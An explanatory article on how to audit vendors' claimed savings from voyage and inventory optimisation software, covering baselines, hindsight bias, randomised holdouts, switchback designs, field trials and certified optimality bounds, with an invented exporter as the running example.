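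A strange baseline can also make an optimiser look bad. In 16 of the 1,464 simulated voyages, the optimised route used more energy than the great circle, in one case by 28%. Seven of the 16 fell within six stormy days in December. The method had used more energy to avoid dangerous seas, which looks like a failure if only energy is compared.

(The same simulations show why an auditor should ask how a vendor averages. In the Atlantic without sails, total energy over the year fell by 34%, but the average of the 366 daily percentages was 27.5%. The total is higher because the largest savings came on the voyages that used the most energy. An operator that wants to know about its yearly bill needs the total.)

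Sometimes software fails to beat even a simple baseline. In ABS's *Ship Energy Performance Framework Case Study*, an owner who had hired a routing provider asked ABS, an American firm that inspects and certifies ships, to check one voyage. ABS estimated that the ship burned 726 tonnes of fuel in 430 hours, about 12% more than the 646 tonnes it would have burned on the great circle route in the same time. The case study doesn't establish whether the advice was bad, the forecast was wrong or the master had ignored both.

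A subtler weakness is that the comparison uses the master's plan as it stood on the day of departure. Sofar Ocean argues that masters change their plans as the weather changes, so the original plan is almost sure to be worse than what they would have done. It says other vendors' methods "can easily double" the estimated savings. Sofar has a commercial interest in criticising those vendors, but its argument is sound.

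Sofar's own formula can show savings even when the software's advice wasted fuel. Each day it compares the new advice with the previous day's, calculates the cost of both under the latest forecast, and adds the difference to the total. Suppose Monday's forecast shows a storm and the software recommends a detour, which counts as a saving. On Tuesday the storm has disappeared from the forecast and the software recommends returning to the direct route, which counts as a second saving. The total now includes two savings, although the ship burned extra fuel on an unnecessary detour. The formula also does not account for what the master would have done without Sofar.

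Measuring how well the old method worked can correct a weak baseline. For 50 voyages made before the optimiser was introduced, the hypothetical exporter could compare the modelled fuel use of each master's original plan with that of the route the ship then sailed. If the sailed routes typically used 3% less fuel than the plans, the baseline should be 3% below the plan. For new voyages, the exporter's planners could write and date their own plan before they see the optimiser's.

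### Planning with weather that has already happened

SINTEF's software and the method in *BERS* both planned routes using a record of the weather the ship would meet, but a real system has only forecasts. Marjanović et al. (2026) note that errors in North Atlantic wind speed forecasts grow non-linearly over five days, and SINTEF's crossing takes 18 days.

An invented example shows how this hindsight inflates a saving. A ship can take a short northern route or a longer southern one. A storm hits the northern route on half of departures and can't be predicted from the forecast. The northern route burns 300 tonnes of fuel in fair weather and 400 in the storm, while the southern always burns 340.

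| Planner | Choice | Average fuel | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | Always north | 350 tonnes | Baseline |
| Optimiser with forecasts | Always south | 340 tonnes | 2.9% |
| Optimiser with recorded weather | North when fair, south in a storm | 320 tonnes | 8.6% |

The optimiser with recorded weather chooses from the same routes as the one with forecasts, but it calculates each route's cost from the weather that actually occurred. If its search finds the cheapest route, it can never do worse than the forecast-based optimiser. Its saving is therefore an upper limit for a real system, provided that both are measured against the same baseline.

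SINTEF's 14.22% is an upper limit of this kind, since voyage A needs no knowledge of the weather. The 6.96% is harder to interpret because voyage B also had hindsight. Precioso and colleagues say they don't claim their method is robust to forecast errors.

How far real savings fall below the limit depends on the ship and the route. *Mitigating stochastic uncertainty from weather routing for ships with wind propulsion* (2023) covers more than a thousand simulated departures on three routes, for ships with Flettner rotors, spinning cylinders that work like sails. Uncertain forecasts reduced the savings by up to 44% when the ship fixed its route in advance. Updating the route during the voyage reduced the uncertainty. For a passage of about 20 hours, *SWR-Viz* (2025) reports 57.30 tonnes of fuel for a route planned on reconstructed waves and 58.97 tonnes for one planned on a forecast. This difference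 of roughly 3% is as large as many of the savings in dispute.

Blue Visby's published savings shrink as the studies get closer to real operation. A simulation of 284 past voyages gave 25.6%, a 2023 pilot gave a potential 18.9% over ten voyages, and the trial with two ships gave 17.3%. Hindsight may explain part of the decline, but ten voyages and two ships are too few to tell.

Michel and Dupuy (2024) describe a good remedy in *About the impact of using weather forecasts in statistical weatherrouting studies*. They retrieve the forecasts that meteorologists issued at the time and replay each past voyage, choosing a new route every day using only the forecast available that morning. This takes much more computing time, so the invented exporter's auditor could apply it to a random sample of voyages. The auditor should then judge every route against the weather that occurred.

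### Leaving out the voyages where nobody followed the advice

The second Blue Visby trial involved 16 gas tankers that the trading company Marubeni had chartered. Over three months and 40 voyages, the system issued about 31 recommendations to slow down, which the operator could refuse. PortNews reports that the projected saving averaged 29%, and that results from the ships that followed the advice confirmed this figure. It doesn't give the number of ships that followed the advice.

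The 29% can't be the average across all 40 voyages. Even if the operator had followed all 31 recommendations, each on a different voyage of equal size, the average would be 29% × 31/40, or about 22%. If it had followed half of them, the average would be about 11%.

The ships that slowed down probably also differed from those that didn't. An operator is most likely to accept a later arrival when nobody is waiting for the cargo, and to refuse when a delay would be expensive. The saving on the ships that slowed down therefore doesn't show how much the others would have saved by doing the same, or what other costs the delay would have caused.

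Sofar reports two measures of savings. "Delivered" gains assume that the crew followed all the advice, while "realized" gains count only the advice it did follow. The company's headline claim is that its software "delivered" average fuel savings of 6.9% per voyage in 2025, but it is unclear which of the two measures this figure uses.

The invented exporter's agreed claim covers all 240 voyages, so where staff rejected a plan, the auditor should use the voyage's actual cost. The auditor can report the voyages where staff accepted the plan separately. If the gap between the two results is large, the exporter should find out why its staff keep rejecting plans.

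### What DNV and Bureau Veritas reviewed

Vendors increasingly ask classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and inspect them, to review how the vendors calculate savings. Customers could easily mistake a review of the method for confirmation of the savings.

In June, Syroco (2026) announced that the Norwegian classification society DNV had verified its method for estimating the benefits of its voyage optimisation software. The review covered two uses of the software, arriving at a set time with the least fuel and arriving as early as possible. DNV found that the method estimates benefits consistently and lets users see both the reconstructed voyage and the reference voyage. Syroco says the review doesn't certify any savings figure. DNV's Mikael Johansson said there are no established standards for assessing the benefits of voyage optimisation, so how a vendor defines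 the voyage without its service is "decisive".

Using the same method throughout stops a vendor from picking a new baseline for each voyage. But the method can still consistently overstate savings, as a constant-speed reference may.

The French classification society Bureau Veritas (2025) reviewed Blue Visby's method in May of that year. The method compares the routes and speeds of real voyages with simulated voyages that follow the system's advice, so the unobserved voyage is the optimised one rather than the baseline. Bureau Veritas examined the data, the simulations, whether the method covers all significant factors, and whether the result is neutral between parties with different financial interests. It judged the simulations accurate but said it would continue to validate assumptions and consolidate findings with the Blue Visby team on a representative sample of voyages, so the review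 didn't settle how much the system saves.

The vendors' own averages are still only claims. Syroco's announcement of the DNV review gives average fuel savings of "around 10%", but elsewhere the company promises "up to 10%" less fuel per voyage. An average can equal the maximum only if every voyage saves the same amount. The Maritime Executive's *Data-Driven Voyage Optimization Shortens Atlantic Transit by 2.5 Days*, a press release from the vendor Amphitrite, claims that a crane vessel emitted "up to 18%" less carbon dioxide. It doesn't state the baseline, so nobody can test the figure. Sofar quotes a shipping customer who has heard promises of 5–10% savings so often that they no longer believe any of them.

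### Adjusting the exporter's baseline for prices and cargoes

The invented exporter's ledger used last year's average cost of $900,000 a voyage as the baseline. This avoids ship models, but it assumes that the old method would have cost the same this year. A fall in fuel prices would make the optimiser look better than it is, and a rise would make it look worse. A change in the mix of cargoes and destinations can distort the result in either direction.

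The auditor can correct for this by applying this year's prices and routes to last year's way of working. Suppose the planners' voyages used 500 tonnes of fuel on average, and the price has fallen from $600 to $540 a tonne. The same fuel would now cost $30,000 less per voyage. Suppose also that last year the exporter made 120 long voyages at $1 million each and 120 short ones at $800,000, an average of $900,000. This year it made 102 long and 138 short, which would have averaged $885,000 at last year's costs. If ship hire has also risen by $500 a day, that adds $15,000 to a 30-day voyage.

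| Invented exporter, per voyage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Last year's average cost | $900,000 |
| Cheaper fuel | −$30,000 |
| More short voyages | −$15,000 |
| Dearer ship hire | +$15,000 |
| Adjusted baseline | $870,000 |
| Actual cost, including demurrage, financing and the vendor's fee | $849,000 |
| Net gain | $21,000 (2.4%) |

The net gain has fallen from $51,000 a voyage to $21,000, or from $12.24 million a year to $5.04 million. Even the lower figure may slightly overstate the optimiser's gain. When fuel is cheap and hire is expensive, good planners speed up to return the ship sooner, so at this year's prices the exporter's staff would probably have found a cheaper plan than last year's.

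If the adjusted baseline could be wrong by 3% in either direction, the optimiser's effect lies between a loss of about $5,000 a voyage and a gain of about $47,000. The whole range is below the 12% saving the vendor claims, but the exporter still can't tell whether the optimiser saves anything.

Comparing an optimiser's results with real voyages can give a noticeably different estimate from comparing them with modelled ones. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026) reports on an airline trial of flight plans that avoid condensation trails. In one group of flights, the estimated reduction was 47–75% against a control group and 35–61% against modelled plans for the same flights. The ranges overlap, so the two methods may agree, but an operator deciding whether to keep paying a vendor might want a narrower range. The invented exporter can get one by letting its own planners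 handle a randomly chosen share of this year's voyages.

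## Switching the optimiser on and off in a controlled experiment

If a random draw decides who plans each voyage, the invented exporter no longer has to model voyages that nobody sailed. The optimiser and the exporter's own planners are equally likely to get calm weather, urgent cargoes and congested ports. The two groups of voyages will still differ by luck, but the exporter can calculate how large that difference is likely to be, and it shrinks as the number of voyages grows. If the gap in average cost is much larger than luck would produce, the optimiser probably caused it.

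The experiment works even if the optimiser is opaque, because the auditor compares two sets of invoices and doesn't need to know why the software chose a route. It also deals with causes that nobody recorded. The adjusted baseline allowed for fuel prices, ship hire and the mix of voyages because the exporter had figures for them. It could not allow for a new terminal manager in Alexandria who unloads ships faster, but a random draw gives both groups the same chance of benefiting from the faster unloading.

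### Running the test

Testing the optimiser against a holdout takes five steps:

1. Choose the unit. A voyage suits the invented exporter because each has its own plan and invoices. If the exporter keeps a ship for several voyages in a row, the ship is a better unit, since the plan for one voyage determines where the next begins.
2. Fix the measures and the stopping date in advance. The main measure should be the full cost of a voyage, as in the agreed claim. An auditor who checks the results ten times along the way, and stops as soon as they look significant, will find a difference where none exists about one time in five, rather than the intended one in twenty.
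3. Randomise. The auditor makes the draw once the sales contract has set the cargo and dates, but before anyone has planned the voyage. Separate draws for long and short voyages stop one group from getting most of the long ones.
4. Check compliance. Planners may copy the optimiser's plan for a held-out voyage, or override the optimiser on one of its own. The auditor should record this but still compare the groups as drawn. Copying dilutes the result. If planners copy the optimiser on one held-out voyage in five, a true saving of 5.7% will appear as about 4.6%.
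5. Estimate the saving with an interval. For two groups of n voyages each, the usual 95% interval is

difference ± 1.96 × spread × √(2/n)

The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far a voyage's cost typically lies from the average. If the auditor repeated the test many times, about 95% of the confidence intervals would contain the true saving.

### How many voyages the exporter needs

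The same formula shows how long the test must run. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The first condition contributes the 1.96 below and the second the 0.84:

n per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread / effect)²

An arm is one of the two groups. Assume that the invented exporter's voyage costs have a spread of 15% of the average.

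| Saving to detect | Voyages per arm | Time needed at 240 voyages a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (the vendor's claim) | 25 | 2.5 months |
| 5.7% (net gain in the ledger) | About 110 | 11 months |
| 2.4% (net gain after adjusting the baseline) | About 610 | 5 years |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many voyages. The exporter could therefore test the vendor's claim of a 12% saving in a single season, but would need five years to find out whether a saving of 2.4% is real, by which time it would probably be using a different optimiser.

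The auditor can shorten the test by reducing the spread in voyage costs. Much of the variation comes from things the exporter knows before departure, such as distance, cargo and fuel price. A baseline cost model can predict each voyage's cost from these, and the auditor can then analyse the gap between actual and predicted cost. Errors in the model don't bias the comparison, because the random draw distributes them across both groups. If the model cuts the spread from 15% to 6%, the exporter needs only 98 voyages per arm to detect a saving of 2.4%, which takes about ten months.

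Suppose the exporter runs the test for a year with 120 voyages in each arm, and the optimiser's voyages cost 2.4% less. With a spread of 6%, the interval for the saving runs from 0.9% to 3.9%, or about $8,000 to $34,000 a voyage. The optimiser very probably saves money, though far less than the vendor reported. With the original spread of 15%, the interval would run from −1.4% to 6.2%, and the board would learn little from the test.

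A 10% holdout would be large enough to check the vendor's 12% saving, but too small to decide whether the optimiser is worth its fee. With 24 voyages in the holdout and 216 with the optimiser, the test can reliably detect a saving of at least about 9% if the spread is 15%, or 3.6% if it is 6%.

### When one ship's plan changes another ship's cost

These calculations assume that the plan for one voyage does not affect the cost of another. Statisticians call such an effect interference, and it occurs when ships share a berth.

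Suppose the optimiser is good at booking early slots at a busy terminal in Alexandria that only the invented exporter's ships use. Waiting costs fall by $20,000 for each optimiser ship and rise by $20,000 for each held-out ship, which waits longer. The test shows a difference of $40,000 a voyage, or 4.6% of the adjusted baseline, but the terminal still handles the same number of ships. If the optimiser planned every voyage, its ships would compete only with one another for slots, and the saving would be zero.

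Errors of this size are plausible. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which the bias from interference could be as large as the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

The auditor can look for interference by varying the size of the holdout. Suppose the optimiser plans a quarter of the voyages to some randomly chosen ports and three-quarters of the voyages to others. Without interference, the held-out ships should cost the same to run in both groups. If they cost more where the optimiser plans more voyages, it is probably lowering its own ships' costs by raising theirs.

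Another way to deal with a shared berth is to put every ship on the same method at the same time, then switch them all.

### Switching everything at once

On-off tests are easiest with a device whose effect starts and stops quickly. The TR Lady, a bulk carrier chartered by Cargill, has three rotor sails (Flettner rotors). According to Offshore Energy's *LR confirms performance of Anemoi rotor sails after 167 on-off tests*, the ship gained speed and used less engine power when the sails were switched on. Each test compares the ship with itself, and the wind and waves should be nearly the same with the sails on and off.

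Anemoi, which makes the sails, calculated the headline saving of 9.1% of propulsion fuel with a performance model over eight consecutive voyage legs, rather than by averaging those 167 comparisons. Lloyd's Register, a classification society, checked the method and found that the model's predictions agreed closely with measurements. It is sensible to test the model with short experiments and then use it to cover the rest of the voyage. The same model gave a saving of 21% for one 22-day crossing of the North Pacific, so the saving depends heavily on the route. The article doesn't explain how the crew chose when to run the tests. Choosing the times at random would have ruled out a preference for favourable winds.

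An optimiser's effects last longer than a rotor sail's. When the exporter switches it off, ships already at sea continue on the routes it chose, and the queue it helped to create remains outside the port. A switchback experiment, which alternates the whole system between the optimiser and the old method over randomly assigned periods, has to allow for this carry-over. The design comes from feeding trials on dairy cattle. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the central trade-off between switching often, which balances the two methods over time, and running each method long enough for the effects of the previous one to fade.

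Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, set out a careful version of the procedure. The experimenter divides time into blocks in advance, randomly draws a method for each block and, when analysing the results, discards the start of each block for as long as the previous method could still have an effect. In their example, a taxi platform tests a fare of $2.20 a mile against $2 on 20,000 ride requests, in 20 blocks of 1,000. The platform has made only 20 independent assignments, so an analysis that treats every request as a separate experiment will greatly understate the uncertainty.

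Their test works with few blocks and needs no assumption about how costs rise and fall over the year. The auditor first supposes that each block would have cost the same under either method. If so, the auditor can relabel the blocks in every possible way and calculate the difference in cost between the methods each time. If few relabellings give a difference as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it.

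The exporter's long voyages make a switchback difficult. Suppose the effects of each plan last the 25 days of a passage. With monthly blocks, the exporter would have to discard the first 25 days of every month and could use only about 43 of its 240 voyages. With two-month blocks it could use about 140, but it would have only six blocks. There are 64 ways to label six blocks on or off, and reversing all the labels gives a difference of the same size in the opposite direction. Even the most extreme result would therefore have a 3% probability (2/64) of arising by luck. With five blocks, that probability could not fall below 6%, so the test could not reach the usual 5% threshold however good the optimiser was.

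Running the experiment in several places at once can make up for having too little time. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) proposes a design in which several units switch during the same experiment and which allows for carry-over. In simulations on e-commerce data, it gave more precise estimates than comparable designs. If the invented exporter ships to six main ports and switches the optimiser on a separate two-month schedule for each, it has 36 assignments a year instead of six. This works only if ships bound for different ports don't compete for the same berth in Santos.

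People may also change their behaviour because they expect a switch. A terminal that knows the optimiser will return on Monday might hold back its cheap slots until then. The auditor should therefore keep the schedule secret until each block begins. Liu and Zhong provide a test for this problem and another for carry-over. The carry-over test checks whether plans from more than a given number of days ago still affect costs. It starts with a short period and lengthens it until it detects no further effect. The result is a minimum estimate of how long carry-over lasts, because a small experiment can easily miss a weak effect that lasts longer.

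### Why a better forecast can look too good or not good enough

Carry-over and shared capacity can push an estimate in different directions. Chen and colleagues worked out those directions for a warehouse in which many products share limited space. Two methods order stock using the same rule but different forecasts of demand, and unmet demand is lost. They compared three designs:

- In an item-level design, each product keeps one method throughout. The invented exporter's holdout is similar, with voyages in place of products.
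- In a switchback, all products use the same method in any one period.
- In a pairwise design, every product gets a new random draw in every period.

The bias depends on how the new forecast is better. Suppose first that the old forecast is too low on average and the new one is closer to real demand. The new method usually orders more and has more stock left at the end of a period. In a switchback, that period pays for the leftover stock, and the old method may inherit it for free in the next. When leftover stock is the only source of bias, its size is approximately

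bias = −unit cost × (leftover with new method − leftover with old method)

If a unit costs $5 and the new method leaves 10 units instead of 2, the switchback understates the gain by $40 per product per period. An item-level design overstates the gain when space is tight. Products on the new method take space from products on the old one, which then sell less than they would if every product used the old method.

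If both forecasts are right on average but the new one has smaller errors, the switchback overstates the gain. The old method's larger errors leave more stock behind, and its cost counts against the old method even though the stock carries over to the new one. The item-level comparison is roughly right if there are many products, because the shortage of space affects both methods equally.

| Advantage of the new forecast | Switchback | Item-level | Pairwise |
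|---|---|---|---|
| Less of an underestimate on average | Usually understates the gain | Overstates it when space is tight | Never overstates it by more than item-level, and may understate it |
| Smaller errors, same average | Overstates the gain | About right with many products | Overstates it about as much as a switchback |

Chen and colleagues found the same patterns in simulations that used demand data from 898 Chinese fresh-food stores and let customers buy a similar product when their first choice ran out. The switchback estimates were also much more scattered, because a seven-day test has few periods to assign. They warn against switchbacks for inventory and recommend item-level designs when space is ample or the forecasts differ mainly in the size of their errors, and pairwise designs when space is tight and the forecasts differ in their averages. Their theory assumes that orders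 arrive immediately, so the directions are less certain for goods that spend weeks at sea.

Chen and colleagues did not study ships, but an auditor can reason about them in a similar way, with the berth in place of the warehouse and the queue in place of leftover stock. The bias is reversed, because leftover stock helps the next method and a queue hurts it. If the optimiser saves money by spreading out arrivals, the planners start with a quiet port, and a switchback understates the optimiser's gain. If it sends many ships at once to catch a low port fee, the planners start with a long queue, and the switchback overstates the gain. The auditor should therefore record the queue at every switch.

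Methods can also interfere through data. The invented exporter's optimiser learns from past voyages, including those the exporter's planners manage. Suppose it always picks the terminal with the best average record. If it managed every voyage, it might never get data showing that a neglected terminal has improved. During the test, the planners try that terminal and the optimiser learns from their results, so it performs better in the test than it would alone.

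Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, show that the worse of two methods can win a test in which they share data. In their model, a method that never explores keeps losing money at a steady rate when it runs alone, but its total loss levels off when it shares data with a method that does explore. If the worse method's fault is exploring too much, the test still identifies the better method in the cases they analyse.

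They suggest a check that fits how companies usually introduce software. The operator gradually raises the share of decisions made by the method that appeared to win the test. If the overall result gets worse as the share rises, the test probably picked the wrong method.

### What field trials of ordering software found

The best-documented randomised trials of learned policies in logistics come from online retail and are several years old. In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues randomly assigned 10,000 products to either a learned ordering policy or the existing production system for 26 weeks. The learned policy reduced inventory by about 12%, give or take 6 percentage points, with no statistically significant change in revenue.

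*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed this trial and added two trials of a newer policy. Many of the same Amazon researchers worked on both papers. The new analysis estimates that inventory fell by 15.2% in the first trial, which is within the earlier estimate's margin of error. Because both estimates come from the same trial, readers should count them as one trial.

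| Change compared with the existing system | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Not measurable | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Inventory | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Quantity ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | Not measurable |
| Sales | Not measurable | +3.4% | +1.8% |

The reward is income from sales minus the cost of newly ordered stock. In simulations on past data, the policy from Trial 1 earned over 20% more reward than a standard ordering rule. In the field, its reward didn't measurably differ from that of the production system, which used a rule of the same type. The products and dates differed, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but a company that had relied on the simulation would have expected a large gain.

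Trial 1 also shows why an auditor should look at several measures. The 15.2% fall in inventory would have looked like a clear success on its own, but the policy also ordered 31.1% more, possibly because suppliers didn't deliver everything. The policy was trained in a simulator that assumed full deliveries, while the newer policy's simulator allowed for partial ones. If suppliers received larger orders than they could fill, some of the cost may have moved to them.

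The gains in Trials 2 and 3 are more convincing, but an auditor can't treat them as net gains, because the reward has no separate charge for storage and the policy in Trial 2 held 11.1% more stock. All three trials were also run at the item level. If the warehouses were full, the extra stock in Trial 2 would have taken space from the comparison products and inflated the result. In Trial 1, the learned policy would have freed up space for the comparison products, so the trial may have understated the policy's benefit.

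The newest large deployment covers far more products, but the evidence for it is weaker. Xie and colleagues report three comparisons of the policy that now orders stock for Alibaba, and none is a randomised experiment.

In July 2024, Alibaba tried the policy on 10% of its international products. The average time their stock spent in the warehouse fell by 9.53 days compared with the other 90%. But the company had picked products with serious inventory problems. Products often get into that state through bad luck, such as an order placed just before demand fell, and would have recovered somewhat under any method.

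In April 2025 Alibaba extended the policy to all international products and 87% of domestic ones. It then simulated what the old methods would have ordered, using the actual delivery times. The simulation gave an estimated reduction in stock of one day for international products and two for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in stockouts. The figure for international products is much smaller than the pilot's, which suggests how much the pilot's result depended on which products were chosen. Alibaba values the reduction in stock at 350 million yuan, which saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs.

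Stock turned over about 20% faster in July and August 2025 than a year earlier, though Xie and colleagues acknowledge that other changes during the year could explain this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating the whole account as company-reported evidence rather than independently audited accounting.

Alibaba could fill the gap with little disruption by holding out a random 2% of its 100,000 products while the policy managed the rest. The holdout would contain 2,000 products, far more units than the invented exporter could have.

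### Lost savings, rare disasters and new versions

An operator that believes in its optimiser will object that a holdout wastes money. If the invented exporter's true net gain is $21,000 a voyage, holding out 120 voyages costs it $2.52 million. Holding out 60 costs half as much and, with a spread of 6%, can still detect a saving of 2.5%, compared with 2.2% for 120 voyages. If the contract requires the exporter to compensate the vendor for lost fees, that could add as much as $1.08 million for 60 voyages.

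The exporter pays the first of these costs only if the optimiser works. If the optimiser loses $5,000 a voyage, which the adjusted baseline couldn't rule out, then holding out 60 voyages saves $300,000. The test could also show that the exporter should stop paying the vendor's fee.

Rare disasters are a more serious limitation. If 120 optimiser voyages pass without a grounding or a lost cargo, the true rate could still be as high as 2.5% (roughly 3/120, at 95% confidence), which would mean six disasters a year across all 240 voyages. If the optimiser raises the chance of a $5 million loss from 0.1% to 0.5% a voyage, the added risk costs $20,000 a voyage on average, which cancels almost all of the $21,000 gain. But there is a 55% chance that none of the 120 voyages suffers such a loss, and the test would then show a substantial saving.

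The auditor should track warning signs that occur more often than accidents, such as near misses, small safety margins and voyages through rough seas, and should also test the optimiser on invented emergencies. Running the experiment for longer is a poor alternative because the exporter would have to wait for accidents.

The result applies to the version of the optimiser that the exporter tested. The vendor may retrain it a month later, or may have assigned extra staff to the exporter's account during the test. At Alibaba's planned pace of retraining, a year-long experiment would cover eight or nine versions and measure their average performance.

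The hypothetical exporter could freeze the optimiser's version during the test and keep a small holdout running afterwards. A permanent holdout of 5% of voyages, or 12 a year, could reliably detect only differences of about 5% or more, even with the smaller spread. It would reveal a severe failure but not the gradual loss of a 2.4% saving. The holdout would also keep the exporter's planners in practice, so that later tests compare the optimiser with people who can still do the job. If the vendor logs probabilities, estimates based on them can help between experiments.

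## Checking decisions against mathematical bounds and independent benchmarks

A field experiment compares the optimiser with the exporter's own planners, so it can't show whether both are wasteful. If the optimiser's voyages cost 2.4% less than the planners' but a better plan would have saved 10%, the invoices would show only the 2.4%. An auditor can look for the missing saving in the plans themselves, even if the optimiser is opaque, because checking a plan is much easier than finding one. The auditor first confirms that the plan satisfies every constraint, then calculates how far its cost is above a proven lower bound.

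### A small transport problem, checked in full

Suppose origin A holds 60 units of grain and origin B holds 40. Destinations X and Y need 50 units each. Moving one unit costs:

| | To X | To Y |
|---|---|---|
| From A | 4 | 6 |
| From B | 5 | 3 |

An optimiser delivers a plan that sends 40 units from A to X, 20 from A to Y, 10 from B to X and 30 from B to Y. The feasibility check takes four additions: A sends 60, B sends 40, and X and Y each receive 50. The plan respects the constraints and costs

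40×4 + 20×6 + 10×5 + 30×3 = 420

The auditor could look for a cheaper plan, but failing to find one would prove nothing. A lower bound gives a firmer answer. To build one, give each location a price: A 0, B −3, X 4 and Y 6. These can be read as the tariff of an imaginary haulier who charges one fee to collect a unit and another to deliver it. (The negative price means that the haulier pays the exporter 3 for every unit collected at B.)

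| Route | Haulier's charge | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| A to X | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 |
| A to Y | 0 + 6 = 6 | 6 |
| B to X | −3 + 4 = 1 | 5 |
| B to Y | −3 + 6 = 3 | 3 |

The haulier never charges more than the real cost. The total bill is also the same for every permitted plan, since every plan collects 60 units at A and 40 at B and delivers 50 each to X and Y:

60×0 + 40×(−3) + 50×4 + 50×6 = 380

Every permitted plan therefore costs at least 380. The optimality gap is the distance between a plan's cost and the lower bound, as a share of the bound:

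(420 − 380) / 380 = 10.5%

The prices also show where the waste is. The real cost exceeds the haulier's charge only on the route from B to X, by 4 a unit. The plan sends 10 units on that route, which accounts for the whole excess of 40. If B sends all its grain to Y, and A sends 50 units to X and 10 to Y, the cost is 380. That matches the bound, so no permitted plan is cheaper.

Solvers for problems of this kind calculate the prices along with the plan. The auditor doesn't have to trust the solver, because anyone can repeat the four comparisons in the table. Badly chosen prices that pass those comparisons still give a true bound, but a weaker one. For example, with B at −2 and Y at 5, the bound would be 370 and the same plan would appear to have a gap of 13.5%.

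A plan that costs less than the bound must contain an error. Sending 50 units from A to X and 50 from B to Y would cost only 350, but B doesn't have 50 units.

The invented exporter's feasibility check must cover more: each ship's capacity, its depth in the water when loaded, the delivery dates, and whether the plan requires any ship to be in two places at once. A short program can apply these checks to all 24,000 plan revisions a year. The auditor should take the limits from the sales contracts, the ships' documents and the ports' rules, because an optimiser may break any limit that is missing from the vendor's settings.

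### Ships that can't be split

The transport problem was easy partly because grain can be divided freely. An exporter can't hire two-thirds of a ship, and requiring whole numbers makes it harder to find the best plan and to prove that no other plan is better.

Suppose the invented exporter must move 100,000 tonnes. A large ship carries 60,000 tonnes for $900,000 ($15 a tonne), and a small one carries 40,000 tonnes for $650,000 ($16.25 a tonne). The cheapest permitted plan uses one of each and costs $1.55 million.

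To get a lower bound, a solver first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the simplified problem, called a relaxation. Dropping a constraint cannot raise the lowest possible cost, so the relaxation's lowest cost is a valid bound for the real problem. Here the relaxed plan hires one and two-thirds large ships for $1.5 million, and the real plan appears to have a gap of 3.3%.

The solver can raise the bound by splitting the problem into two cases. With at most one large ship, at least 40,000 tonnes must travel at $16.25 a tonne, so the cost is at least $1.55 million. With two or more large ships, the cost is at least $1.8 million. Every permitted plan therefore costs at least $1.55 million, and the gap is zero. Real solvers split cases like this thousands of times, and often run out of time before the gap closes.

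A large gap can therefore mean either a bad plan or a weak bound. *A Benchmark Generator of Realistic Logistic Transport Networks with Nonlinear Edge Costs* (2026) measures both problems on artificial freight networks. On ten small networks, rounding the relaxed plan to whole numbers gave a cost 22.9% above the bound on average, while a general-purpose solver with a time limit came within 3.2%. On the hardest networks, the solver failed outright. An operator that required a gap below 5% on every problem would accept mediocre plans for easy problems and reject excellent plans for hard ones.

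Calculating the bound can take a lot of computation. According to *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026), one relaxation of a worldwide container network has about 229 million variables and 15 million constraints. The invented exporter, which plans about five voyages a week, has a far smaller problem.

### Certificates that a separate program can check

If a vendor reports a gap of 1% using a bound its solver calculated, the auditor has to decide whether to trust the solver. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) points out that solvers occasionally return wrong answers because of rounding during the calculation or mistakes in their code. A modern solver can have several hundred thousand lines of code. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) argues that proving all of it correct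 is unrealistic, and that it is more practical to have the solver supply a proof of each answer.

Cheung and colleagues designed a file format for such proofs, called VIPR. The solver writes its argument as a list of statements, and a separate, much simpler program checks them in order. Each new statement must follow from earlier ones by a simple rule:

- Multiply constraints by chosen numbers and add them up. The location prices in the transport problem are multipliers of this kind.
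- Round up. If a cargo needs at least 1.67 ships, it needs at least two.
- Assume each of two cases in turn, and keep whatever holds in both. This is how the bound for the exporter's ships rose to $1.55 million.

SCIP, a free solver, can now produce these files. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a new mode that calculates without rounding errors and can write out a proof of its result. Other researchers have built a checker for these proofs and formally verified its code.

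SCIP's exact mode was roughly ten times slower overall than its normal mode. With a two-hour limit, it solved 161 of 350 test runs, while the normal mode solved 342. The proof file also generally doesn't prove that SCIP correctly simplified the problem before the main search. SCIP does let the auditor check the final plan against the original problem, so this uncertainty affects the lower bound.

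A solver can supply a useful certificate before it finishes. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) shows that a valid certificate guarantees that the best possible cost lies within a stated range, and offers a second way to check it. The guarantee applies only to the problem in the certificate file. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) notes that this may differ from the intended problem, and adds a separate program to check the input. If the vendor's file omits the holiday closure in Alexandria, for example, the plan may be useless even though the proof is correct.

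For routine audits, running a second solver is probably enough. The exporter could ask for certificates when a dispute over a bound involves a lot of money.

### Public test sets and who keeps their records

An auditor who can't calculate a good bound can test the optimiser on published instances (problems with their data) that many researchers have already tried to solve.

The best-kept records are for vehicle routing, in which trucks of limited capacity deliver from a depot. CVRPLib, a public repository hosted at PUC-Rio, a university in Brazil, lists the best-known solution to each instance. Anyone may submit a better solution, which the site checks before publishing. Anyone who claims that a solution is optimal must cite the method that proved it.

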